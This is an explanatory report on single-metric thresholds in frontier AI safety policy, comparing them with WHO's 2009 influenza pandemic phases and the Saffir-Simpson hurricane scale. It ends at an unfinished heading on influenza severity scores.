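# Single-metric capability thresholds in frontier AI policy

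## What a threshold is and what it has to decide

A threshold is a value or condition, set in advance, at which a rule calls for a different course of action. Weather services, for example, use one to declare a heatwave. In frontier AI policy, which deals with the most capable general-purpose models, companies and governments use thresholds to decide when a model needs closer testing, stronger safeguards, outside review or a halt to its development.

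At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 developers signed voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks, which describe how a company will manage severe risks from its models. The commitments also ask each company to state the thresholds at which it would consider such risks intolerable. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated a framework during 2025. A California law, SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

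Many thresholds use a single metric, meaning a number that a stated procedure produces, such as a test score or a count of users. A single-metric threshold triggers a consequence, or creates a presumption that the consequence applies, when the metric passes a set value. For example, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

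### Why fix a line in advance

If a company sets no threshold and judges each model once it is ready, it will already have paid for the training, and a rival may be about to launch. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that decisions about safeguards may become ad hoc without predefined thresholds. Many frameworks therefore rely on what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy biological weapons, the developer will tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time.

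Some safeguards also take a long time to prepare. A threshold's lead time is the interval between when it is crossed and when the harm it should warn of occurs. A warning three months before the harm is little use to a company that needs six months to secure its servers.

Equal treatment is another reason. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies' thresholds differ in scope and wording and often depend on private tests, so outsiders can neither compare them nor check whether a model has crossed one. A company with a lax threshold puts pressure on its competitors to match it. A common minimum would relieve some of that pressure, though only an overseer with power to audit and penalise could enforce it. A numerical threshold is also quick to apply. A regulator can compare a reported figure with it the same day, while a full assessment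 of a model's effects may take a long time and end in dispute.

Where to set a threshold is partly a question of values. According to the OECD's account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants in a workshop during the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris treated thresholds as answers to the question of how safe is safe enough. They added that a precise-looking probability can conceal the value judgement behind it.

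### From a harm to a number

Before a model is released, nobody can measure the harm it will do, so a threshold has to rest on a series of inferences. People start from a harm they want to prevent, identify a capability that would make it more likely, choose a metric for that capability, set a threshold on the metric, and decide what happens when a model reaches it. A metric that stands in for something harder to measure is called a proxy.

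Anterola and colleagues write out the beginning of this chain for misuse, where a person causes harm with a model's help. For each route to harm, expected yearly harm is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm per success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at one kind of attack, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million. Expected harm is $20 million. If a new model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm becomes $45 million, and the model accounts for the additional $25 million.

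The success rate often depends on several stages that must all succeed. If an attack has five stages and each has a 50% chance, about 3% of attempts succeed. A model that makes one stage certain to succeed only doubles that to about 6%, however well it scores on a test of that stage. Harm also depends on how the model is released. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a factor that equals 1 for a model open to the public through an online service, falls below 1 when access is restricted, and can exceed 1 when anyone can download the model and remove its safety training. The same test score can therefore correspond to quite different amounts of harm.

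For the metric, they use an exercise in which AI agents attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. They call it the best public proxy for the capability that company thresholds describe, and say plainly that it does not estimate the success of real cybercrime. Their other inputs are illustrative assumptions. They found too little evidence to derive any number for biological weapons.

AI policy has several other candidate metrics. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is a language model's average prediction error per token (a word or piece of a word) on text it was not trained on; lower is better. Any test score also depends on the harness, which is the software, tools and settings used to run the model. A test can reach saturation, when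 the best models all score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them.

### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

The types of threshold differ mainly in which step of this chain they apply to. A risk threshold states the unacceptable probability and severity of harm directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template: the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Aviation has long had such thresholds. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Regulators can work with that figure because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have much less data and understanding of this kind,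 although some participants at the Paris workshop replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. Google DeepMind's September 2025 cyber threshold also requires additional expected harm at severe scale, so Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model could reach OpenAI's level but not Google DeepMind's.

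Capability thresholds like these are written descriptions, so someone has to decide which test result counts as reaching the described level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Anthropic's earlier policy because its threshold for automated AI research, though fairly precise, came with no account of how the company would measure it, and the other thresholds had no numbers. xAI and the start-up Magic instead set thresholds as scores on benchmarks, which are standardised tests. A capability threshold becomes a single-metric threshold when someone ties it to one such score.

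A compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The Frontier Model Forum considers compute easy to measure but useful at best as a first filter, since small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless. It prefers capability thresholds as a compromise because they are more closely linked to risk than compute is and easier to assess than risk itself. Most of the industry had already chosen capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this choice more critically, noting that capability thresholds do not express the likelihood or severity of harm.

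A spread measure records how many people or places something has reached, not how harmful it is. The EU places extra duties on online platforms once they have 45 million monthly users, and the World Health Organization's former pandemic phases depended on how many countries and regions an outbreak had reached. Governments could also apply such a measure to AI, since the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit lists "reach" among the criteria for assessing a frontier model's risks.

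The original documents don't use these terms consistently. Some organisations say "risk threshold" where others say "capability threshold". "Red line" usually means a capability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards, but that definition isn't settled either.

### Alert lines and intervention lines

A rule can also put two lines on the same metric. Reaching the lower "alert" line prompts closer testing, while reaching the higher "intervention" line prompts safeguards or a halt. The gap between them allows for measurement error and for improvement between rounds of testing. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, attaches "alert thresholds" to early-warning tests.

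Crossing an alert line does not show that a model is dangerous, but developers have sometimes acted before they knew whether it was. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that after further testing they could not rule out that the models had crossed the capability threshold. These developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

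### Four outcomes

A threshold on any metric sorts models into two groups, and each model is either dangerous or not, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test puts 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones above the threshold.

| | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the line | Hit: 8 | False alarm: 9 | 17 |
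| Below the line | Miss: 2 | Correct silence: 81 | 83 |

The test's sensitivity, the share of dangerous models it flags, is 80%, but only 8 of the 17 models above the line, or 47%, are dangerous. This happens because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, so even a small error rate among the harmless models produces more flags than a high detection rate among the dangerous ones. The effect grows when dangerous models are rarer. With 10 dangerous models among 1,000, the same test flags 8 of them along with 99 harmless ones, and a flagged model has about a 7% chance of being dangerous.

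How much these errors matter depends on what crossing the line triggers. Nine false alarms lead to nine rounds of extra testing at an alert line, but at an intervention line nine harmless models are held back while two dangerous ones are released without added safeguards. Raising the line reduces false alarms but tends to add misses, and lowering it does the reverse, so reducing both at once requires a better test.

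Most of the cells are hard to fill in for real models. A dangerous model below the line looks like a correct silence if nobody has misused it. If safeguards work on a model above the line, they prevent the harm that would have confirmed the hit.

### Goodhart's law

The example also treats the error rates as fixed, but they may change once people know about the rule. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a school under pressure to raise exam results can drill its pupils on the exam, and the results are then a worse measure of what the pupils know.

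In AI policy, developers usually have an incentive to keep measurements low, because they benefit when a model falls below the threshold. A developer might stop a training run just short of a compute limit, or test a model without its best tools, and neither step necessarily makes the model safer. Proxies also become less accurate without any gaming. As training methods improve, developers can get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed compute threshold misses more of the models it should cover.

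### What experts think of thresholds

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked specialists about most of these matters. They invited 268 people from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and only about 113 people answered the last one.

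Respondents agreed most strongly that external actors should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They firmly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43). They agreed that Goodhart's law can affect thresholds (1.20), and more strongly that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). They agreed only weakly that thresholds should be numerical (0.62), and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest such share in the survey.

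Respondents were divided on training compute. The statement that some thresholds should use it averaged 0.28, and answers varied more than for any other statement. Respondents outside the private sector favoured using compute thresholds to pick out models for further scrutiny (0.79), while private-sector respondents leaned slightly against this (−0.17), though the private-sector figure probably comes from about two dozen people. Respondents agreed much more about the limits of compute thresholds. They endorsed the statement that these thresholds should not on their own determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk (1.20), and they disagreed with having a single compute threshold (−0.53).

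A public consultation on the OECD's website, open from late July to 1 October 2024, drew 45 participants. At least three of them also took the survey. Twenty-five participants called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted compute thresholds to be used alongside other kinds of threshold. Three thought compute was sufficient by itself. Fourteen proposed thresholds based on deployment context or user reach, which testing the model alone would not capture.

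These results are opinions from a non-random sample surveyed two years ago. Schuett and colleagues also concede that the survey never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and so may have implied that they are. The survey is better evidence of where specialists disagree than of where any threshold should be set.

### Questions to put to any threshold

A reviewer with a proposed threshold on the desk can start with these:

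- Which harm should it prevent, and by what route would a model contribute to that harm?
- What does the metric stand in for, and what evidence supports each inference between the metric and the harm?
- Does the rule judge a model's total risk or only what it adds to some baseline? *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that if the baseline keeps moving up, overall risk can grow without any single model appearing to add much.
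- Can someone outside the company repeat the measurement and get the same answer?
- How many dangerous models would fall below the line, how many harmless ones above it, and how common are dangerous models to begin with?
- Who benefits from a reading below the line, and what could they do to obtain one?
- What must happen after a crossing, who must do it, and does the lead time leave room for it?
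- Who can move the line, and what reasons must they give?

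## Pandemic phases: an alert scale built on geographical spread

From 1999 to 2013, the World Health Organization (WHO) used a series of phases to tell governments how close the world was to an influenza pandemic. In the version published in April 2009, the two highest phases depended on how many countries and WHO regions had sustained outbreaks of a new virus. Within seven weeks, WHO moved from phase 3 to phase 6, the top of the scale, as a new H1N1 virus, widely known as swine flu, spread. Most people who caught it had a mild illness, and several governments were left with surplus vaccine.

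Critics accused WHO of changing the definition of a pandemic to benefit vaccine makers. WHO convened a committee of outside experts, chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, to review its response. The committee criticised WHO on many points but found no evidence of commercial influence. The committee's report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), is the most detailed record of the episode.

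### The criteria from 1999 to 2009

WHO's 1999 plan based the declaration of a pandemic on both spread and severity. WHO would declare one when a new subtype of influenza virus had caused several outbreaks in at least one country and spread to others, and the pattern of disease made serious illness and death likely in at least one segment of the population. Subtypes, such as H1N1 and H5N1, are named after two proteins on the virus's surface.

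The 2005 revision relied more on judgement. To decide between phases 3, 4 and 5, WHO could consider how fast and where the virus was spreading, how ill it made people, and whether it carried genes from human strains. Phase 6 meant increased and sustained transmission in the general population. Much of the planning in these years was for H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. By May 2007 nearly every member state had a plan that followed the 2005 guidance.

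WHO spent 17 months on the next revision and received more than 600 comments on a public draft. It kept six phases because countries had already built their plans around them, but tried to define them by observable events.

| Phase (2009) | Condition | Probability of a pandemic | Main action in affected countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The virus circulates in animals, with at most sporadic human cases or small clusters | Uncertain | Prepare and rehearse plans |
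| 4 | Verified human-to-human transmission of a new virus able to sustain community-level outbreaks | Medium to high | Rapid containment |
| 5 | Sustained community-level outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region | High to certain | Carry out the national pandemic plan |
| 6 | As phase 5, plus sustained community-level outbreaks in at least one country in another WHO region | Pandemic in progress | As phase 5 |

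A "new virus" meant an animal influenza virus or a reassortant with genes from both animal and human viruses. Severity no longer affected the phase. WHO promised to publish a separate assessment of severity as soon as possible after a pandemic began.

A comparison in CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, shows how the criteria changed. The old phase 5 described spread that was still localised and suggested a virus adapting to humans but perhaps not yet fully transmissible. An official had to interpret that description, whereas anyone with the outbreak reports could check the new criterion of spread in two countries. According to the comparison, the new scale also generally required more human infection for each step up, so the revision did not obviously make the higher phases easier to reach.

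The criteria did change in one respect. Doshi points out in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza*, a 2011 article in WHO's own bulletin, that the 2005 guidance required a new subtype. H1N1 viruses had circulated among humans for decades, so the 2009 virus would not have qualified. It could qualify under the 2009 guidance, which required only a new reassortant.

The country count was less objective than it looked, because the result depended on how WHO divides the world into six administrative regions. In 2009, Thailand and Indonesia belonged to one region and neighbouring Malaysia to another, so sustained outbreaks in those three countries would have met the condition for phase 6. Outbreaks in every country from Canada to Argentina would have kept the alert at phase 5, because all of the Americas form a single region. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic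 Influenza Virus* criticises the top two phases as somewhat artificial for this reason.

Better geographical criteria would not have removed the problem, because any line between a large epidemic and a pandemic is a convention. *The effect of the definition of 'pandemic' on quantitative assessments* explains that simple models of contagion give the word "epidemic" a natural mathematical meaning. When each case infects clearly more than one other person on average, an outbreak tends either to die out early or to become large, with few outcomes in between. The theory gives "pandemic" no such meaning, so estimates of pandemic risk depend on which definition the modeller adopts.

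### From phase 3 to phase 6

The first outbreaks were detected in Mexico and the United States. On 25 April 2009, the day WHO posted the new guidance, its Emergency Committee met for the first time. This panel of experts advises WHO's Director-General under the International Health Regulations, which oblige countries to report dangerous outbreaks. The committee agreed that the situation was a Public Health Emergency of International Concern, the formal alarm under those regulations, but wanted more information before WHO left phase 3.

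Two days later, with confirmed cases in Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom as well, the committee advised moving to phase 4. WHO had designed phase 4 as the point at which to stop an outbreak at its source with antiviral drugs, quarantine and limits on contact. Modelling suggested that such an operation had to start within three weeks. At the same meeting, the committee advised that containment was no longer possible, so the alert came too late for the main action it was meant to trigger.

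WHO announced phase 5 on 29 April, when there were 148 confirmed cases in nine countries. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* describes a further meeting of the Emergency Committee before this step. According to WHO's review committee, however, Director-General Margaret Chan conferred only with the chair, the vice-chair and the rapporteur. They agreed that the virus had technically already met the condition for phase 5, and she told the other members before the public announcement. The reviewers thought such an important decision warranted inviting advice from the full Emergency Committee.

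WHO did not declare phase 6 for another 43 days. By 18 May the United States had reported 5,123 confirmed cases and Mexico 3,103. Japan had reported 129, Spain 103 and the United Kingdom 102, and these three countries lie in two other WHO regions. The figures did not show whether the criterion for phase 6 had been met, because cases among returning travellers and their contacts do not amount to a sustained community outbreak, and the guidance gave no number at which they become one. By 9 June the total had reached 26,563 confirmed cases in 73 countries.

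In May, some member states called on WHO to change its criteria for declaring a pandemic, and severity was central to the discussion. According to *When is a pandemic not a pandemic?* in the pharmaceutical trade publication Scrip, new criteria could make the timing of the go-ahead for vaccine production even more uncertain. On 1 June, participants in WHO's regional teleconferences debated whether to set a severity scale globally or country by country. Some objected to the word "mild", so the participants considered "moderate, aggravated, severe" as an alternative. Doshi reports that WHO briefly considered adding a severity index to the phases but decided it was too complex.

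On 9 June Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official in charge of the response, told reporters that phase 6 would mean wider spread, not more serious illness. He acknowledged that people would naturally be more concerned by a higher number. Two days later the Emergency Committee unanimously advised moving to phase 6. Chan declared the pandemic that evening and said in the same statement that she expected its severity to be moderate, at least in its early days.

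WHO used "moderate" to mean that most patients recovered without hospital treatment, that severe illness in most countries was at about the level of a local influenza season, and that most health systems were coping. But it had not defined the term in advance, and it added to the confusion by using words such as "mild" and "moderate" for both one patient's illness and the pandemic as a whole.

### What the declaration set off

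WHO's guidance called for no new action from affected countries at phase 6, since they were supposed to be carrying out their pandemic plans from phase 5. But WHO's declaration of phase 6 triggered advance-purchase agreements that some governments had signed with vaccine manufacturers.

Governments had to order vaccine long before they could see the results. WHO's laboratories had the first candidate vaccine virus ready on 27 May, two weeks before the declaration, but manufacturers delivered the first finished vaccine only in late September. France ordered 94 million doses, enough for 47 million people at two doses each, and in January 2010 it moved to cancel 50 million. Fewer than one in ten people in France were vaccinated.

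The declaration was not the only cause of the surplus. Planners had assumed two doses per person, but trials showed that one was enough for most people. The virus also grew poorly in the chicken eggs used to make the vaccine, so supplies were short at first. By the time vaccine was plentiful, the public in some countries had lost interest. Phase 6 brought some of the contracts into force, but the size of the orders was based on earlier assumptions about dosage and severity.

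IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) reported that rich countries were disposing of excess vaccine while poorer ones still lacked what they needed. Donors pledged 200 million doses through WHO, which delivered 78 million to 77 countries. The donated vaccine became available only in late February 2010, and by the end of May it had reached 19 of the 44 eligible African countries. Much of the delay came from legal agreements, arguments over liability and missing national distribution plans, which no phase on the scale could have resolved in the middle of an emergency.

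Antiviral drugs reached countries much faster. WHO held three million treatment courses that the manufacturer Roche had donated for a containment operation. Once containment was hopeless, Roche agreed to new terms and WHO sent the drugs to Mexico and 71 lower-income countries. The first shipments arrived on 7 May and the last on 25 May, more than two weeks before phase 6. WHO had rehearsed the operation and was also able to change the purpose of the stock.

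Whether the response was excessive depends partly on how one counts the dead. WHO received reports of about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths. A 2012 modelling study by Dawood, Iuliano and colleagues in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* estimated about 284,500 deaths in the virus's first year (range 151,700 to 575,400). The central estimate is about 15 times the confirmed count, because most people who die of influenza are never tested. The confirmed count is therefore weak evidence that the pandemic was trivial.

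The estimated risk of death per infection was nevertheless low. *The classical definition of a pandemic is not elusive*, the epidemiologist Heath Kelly's reply to Doshi, puts it at between 0.01% and 0.03%, about the same as for seasonal influenza. But seasonal influenza mostly kills old people, whereas 87% of those who died in the United States in the 2009 pandemic were under 65. Compared with a typical season, the risk of death was seven times as high for children and 12 times as high for working-age adults, so an average across all ages concealed much of the harm.

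### Did WHO change the definition?

From 2003, the top of WHO's pandemic preparedness web page described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, five weeks before declaring phase 6, WHO removed the phrase without telling readers. The Council of Europe later cited the edit as evidence that WHO had changed its definition so that it could declare a pandemic without showing that the disease was severe.

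Accounts differ on why WHO changed the text. Doshi traces the edit to a question from a CNN reporter. WHO's review committee says the web manager noticed during a routine check that the text treated "pandemic" and "H5N1 pandemic" as the same thing. The committee thought the unannounced change invited suspicion, and that WHO made matters worse by being slow to admit its part in the confusion.

Doshi compared WHO's plans of 1999, 2005 and 2009 and found no formal definition of pandemic influenza in any of them. WHO had described pandemics and defined phases, and it declared phase 6 because the virus met the phase criteria. Doshi's finding therefore undermines both the charge that WHO changed its definition and WHO's repeated assurances that the definition had stayed the same, because no formal definition existed.

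The timing of the web page edit supports him. WHO posted the new criteria, which had no test of severity, on 25 April, nine days before the edit, so changing the page gave it no new power. Doshi still regards the old sentence as important evidence, because it stood for six years and shows that experts expected any pandemic to be a catastrophe. *Issues around the definitions and severity of pandemic influenza*, a comment from ECDC, the European Union's disease control agency, is more lenient. It argues that the page described what a pandemic could do, and that less informed readers concluded that every pandemic would do it. However, the wording Doshi quotes does not include the word "could".

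The review committee went further in WHO's defence, arguing that none of the three plans had explicitly made severity a required element of a pandemic. That is hard to reconcile with the 1999 plan, which mentions the likelihood of serious illness and death in its sentence on when WHO would declare a pandemic. Yet restoring that sentence might not have changed the outcome in 2009, because it required serious disease in only one segment of the population, and early reports already showed severe and fatal cases among young adults.

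The charge that WHO hurried to phase 6 to help manufacturers has little support. The review committee examined internal documents and interviewed staff, advisers and company representatives, and concluded that WHO had delayed the declaration until sustained community spread in several regions was undeniable. Kelly also thinks the declaration came several weeks late, although he judges it by the classical epidemiological definition of a pandemic rather than WHO's phase criteria. He believes the link with vaccine manufacture was part of the reason for the delay, which would be the opposite of what the critics alleged.

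### Whether spread was the right measure

Doshi accepts that the virus met the criteria but objects to what the criteria measured. Governments keep pandemic plans separate from their ordinary influenza programmes because they expect a pandemic to need a different response. Doshi argues that if the label doesn't indicate severity, the reason for separate plans is in doubt. He also disputes the assumption behind a test of novelty and spread, that a new virus will be dangerous because few people are immune to it. In 2009 relatively few elderly people fell ill, and most of those who did had mild symptoms.

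He adds that people misread the numbers. Other familiar scales, such as hurricane categories, rise with intensity, while WHO's phases rose with the likelihood of encountering the disease. Chan told the review committee that WHO had introduced phases to raise preparedness gradually without alarming the public, but that they had the opposite effect.

Kelly answers that epidemiologists have long defined a pandemic as "an epidemic occurring worldwide, or over a very wide area", which crosses borders and usually affects many people. This definition does not include severity. By that standard, the 2009 outbreak was a true pandemic, though much milder than people had expected. In Kelly's view, mixing severity into the definition allowed critics to claim that there had been no pandemic. ECDC agrees that the outbreak met the classical definition.

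Read literally, this definition would cover seasonal influenza, which crosses borders and infects large numbers of people every year. Kelly therefore also requires almost simultaneous transmission around the world, including outside the usual season. H1N1 met this requirement between April and September 2009. His version is clearer than WHO's count of countries and regions, but it takes longer to apply because nobody can confirm out-of-season spread in both hemispheres during the first days of an outbreak.

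The two men disagree less about how to respond to a pandemic. Kelly would use spread to decide whether there is a pandemic and evidence of severity to decide what to do about it. He suggests that if governments had done this in 2009, they might have ordered far less vaccine or none.

That proposal depends on having reliable evidence before the order deadline, and in 2009 there was none. One early study followed 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, of whom 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. In August, advisers to the US president described a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, about five times the later estimates. As late as September, published fatality rates ranged from 0.3% to 2.5% of confirmed cases. A government using the most alarming of these figures would have bought at least as much vaccine as it did under phase 6.

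Early severity figures were poor for reasons that would affect any new disease. Doctors test the sickest patients first, so the first confirmed cases are not typical. Mexico and some other countries initially admitted every known case to hospital to limit spread, which made their admission rates useless as a sign of severity. Countries with few intensive care beds reported few intensive care patients. Many countries had no figures from a normal influenza season for comparison.

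A weaker version of Kelly's argument holds. Severity data could not have justified cancelling vaccine orders in June, but contracts could have allowed governments to buy in stages and reduce later orders as the evidence improved. This would not have required changing the phase criteria.

### Faults in the measure and faults in the response

The measure itself caused some of the problems. It relied on administrative regions, left officials to decide what "sustained" meant, and set a single phase for the whole world. WHO's review committee heard that countries with early outbreaks found the phases late, while countries reached later found them premature. The virus also spread too fast for six steps to be useful, and WHO went from phase 3 to phase 5 in two days.

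Geographical spread was no better at showing when the emergency had ended. Pandemic viruses usually become seasonal at different times in different places, and counting affected countries does not show when this happens. WHO used judgement to declare the pandemic over on 10 August 2010.

The scale was still an accurate indicator of spread. At phase 5, WHO rated the chance of a pandemic as high to certain, and global spread followed. By September the new virus was the predominant influenza virus worldwide. A metric that measures what it was designed to measure can be a reasonable basis for warning countries that a virus is on its way.

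The most expensive mistakes came from using geographical spread to decide how many vaccine doses to buy. Wide spread is a good reason to check hospital capacity and begin work on a vaccine, but it does not show how severe the disease will be. National plans filled that gap with assumptions from H5N1, which was far deadlier than the 2009 H1N1 virus but hardly spread between people. As a result, a threshold for geographical spread activated plans for a catastrophe.

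Because declaring phase 6 could trigger large payments under the contracts, people also had reason to ask who was advising WHO and what those advisers stood to gain. WHO kept the names of the Emergency Committee secret until the pandemic was over, then disclosed that five members and one adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest. It had judged none of these serious enough to exclude anyone. The review committee found no wrongdoing but considered the secrecy a mistake. A panel whose advice triggers purchases needs public rules on conflicts of interest before it first meets, though a panel that only describes an outbreak can perhaps work in private.

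The committee's main remedy was to separate three uses of the phases: planning ahead, describing the global situation and triggering action. It also proposed a simpler scale, perhaps with only a baseline, an alert phase and a pandemic phase. It wanted to keep severity out of the definition of a pandemic, although *Facts About the Definition of the Pandemic Influenza (H1N1) 2009*, from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, had said that WHO was working to include it. The committee wanted WHO to measure severity separately, using several indicators and stating the uncertainty, and to practise this every year on ordinary influenza.

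### The rewrites of 2013 and 2024

In June 2013, WHO replaced the six phases with four: an interpandemic phase between pandemics, an alert phase that begins when someone identifies a new influenza subtype in humans, a pandemic phase during global spread, and a transition phase as the global risk declines. WHO now moves between phases by assessing global risk from virological, epidemiological and clinical data, instead of counting countries and regions.

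Governments are now supposed to assess the risk in their own countries and choose measures in proportion to it, rather than base them on the global phase. In March 2011, the United Kingdom had already proposed separating national action from the global phases. It had found its first cases in late April 2009, and phases that described the whole world had been little help in managing them.

The flexibility of a general assessment of global risk makes it much harder for outsiders to check. In 2009, they could compare the outbreak reports with the criteria and argue that WHO was late, as some did.

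WHO created a separate system for severity, the Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment, and published a guide to it in 2017. Countries rate how easily the virus spreads, how seriously ill it makes people and how it affects health services and society. They compare each indicator with thresholds from their own past influenza seasons. Because they also use the system in ordinary years, they should have the baselines that many lacked in 2009. Others have put severity on numbered scales, including the United States, which introduced pandemic severity categories in 2007.

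These changes applied only to influenza. For other diseases the International Health Regulations had just one level of alarm, the Public Health Emergency of International Concern. When WHO's Director-General called COVID-19 a pandemic in March 2020, the word had no legal effect under the regulations. In June 2024 member states agreed to add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". An outbreak of a communicable disease qualifies if it is already an international emergency and meets all of these conditions:

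- It has spread widely to and within several countries.
- It has exceeded the capacity of health systems in those countries to respond.
- It has caused substantial social or economic disruption, which can include disruption to travel and trade.
- It requires rapid, equitable and closely coordinated international action that involves all of government and society.

A high risk is enough to meet the criteria on spread, health systems and disruption, so the Director-General does not have to wait for the damage to happen. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, such as the United States.

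Under this definition, wide spread is necessary but no longer sufficient. H1N1 would have met the first condition in June 2009. It is doubtful that it would have met the second, because hospitals in most countries were coping. But so little was known about its severity that a cautious Director-General could have argued that the risk was high. None of the conditions contains a number. The added criteria make a mild but widespread disease less likely to qualify, and they require more judgment from the person applying them.

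The new label may also come to affect who gets medical supplies. Under a separate Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. These terms depend on an annex about sharing pathogens and their benefits, and the agreement needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. If it does, declaring a pandemic emergency will help determine where vaccines go, so manufacturers and governments will again have a direct interest in when WHO declares one.

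## Testing alert scales against outcomes: hurricanes, influenza and COVID-19

To test whether an alert scale gives useful warning, an evaluator first chooses the outcome it should warn of. WHO's pandemic phases, for example, were a fair guide to where influenza would spread but not to how many people it would kill. The evaluator then sorts past cases into hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives, and records how long before the harm each correct alarm came.

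Specificity and positive predictive value help describe the result alongside sensitivity, and lead time is just as important. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that stay below the threshold, and positive predictive value is the share of alarms followed by harm.

Testing an alert scale against outcomes requires a record of past harm. AI policy has little such record so far, but public agencies have counted deaths from hurricanes, influenza and COVID-19, so researchers can test the scales for those hazards.

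### Hurricane categories and deaths from water

The Saffir-Simpson scale sorts hurricanes into five categories by their highest one-minute average wind speed. Category 1 begins at 74 miles per hour, category 3 at 111 and category 5 at 157. The engineer Herbert Saffir devised the scale around 1970 to estimate damage to buildings. Wind speed suits that purpose because strong wind tears off roofs and knocks down walls.

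It is less suitable for predicting deaths, because most people who die in hurricanes drown. Edward Rappaport of the US National Hurricane Center studied direct deaths in the United States from Atlantic hurricanes and tropical storms between 1963 and 2012. Direct deaths exclude later accidents such as poisoning by generator fumes. Water caused nearly nine in ten of the deaths he counted, according to the American Meteorological Society. Storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore, accounted for 49% and flooding from rain for 27%. Security Magazine's *75 Percent of U.S. Deaths From Hurricanes, Tropical Storms are from Water* reports that wind and tornadoes accounted for only 10 to 15%.

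The causes of death also changed over time. A later Hurricane Center study, described in FOX Weather's *Most deaths during hurricanes caused by flooding from rainfall, study finds*, covered 442 direct deaths between 2013 and 2022. Rain flooding caused nearly 60% of these deaths and surge only about one in ten, according to the journalist Michael Lowry. Hurricane Ian in 2022 caused 41 of the 50 surge deaths. *Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities* attributes 36% of deaths from 1963 to 2024 to freshwater flooding and 33% to surge. Surge kills many people in a few storms, so its share of deaths depends heavily on which years a study covers.

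Wind speed is a particularly poor guide to rain. Heavy rain often falls far from a storm's centre and can continue long after the wind has weakened, as Rappaport noted in FOX Weather's *Storm surge from hurricanes, tropical storms kills more in US than wind*. About a quarter of US deaths from these storms occur away from the coast, according to NOAA. Tropical Storm Allison never became a hurricane, so it had no category, but it killed about 40 people in 2001, many of them in floods around Houston.

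The category can also mislead people about surge, which depends on a storm's size and the shape of the seabed as well as its wind. Hurricane Charley struck Florida in 2004 as a category 4 storm with a surge of about 7 feet. Hurricane Ike, a much larger storm, reached Texas in 2008 as a category 2 with a surge of about 20 feet. Coastal residents who relied on category alone to decide whether to evacuate would have been more worried about Charley.

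The figures on causes of death show that a warning about wind leaves out the main ways people die. Wind speed could still predict some drownings, because stronger hurricanes tend to push more water ashore. These examples and percentages do not give the scale's sensitivity. To measure it, a researcher would have to list every storm, set a number of deaths that counts as a disaster, and count how many disasters fell below a chosen category.

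The Hurricane Center kept the scale but in 2010 removed the surge heights listed for each category. In 2017 it began issuing separate storm surge warnings, so forecasters can warn a town about a dangerous surge even when the storm's category is low.

### Influenza: from one ratio to two scores

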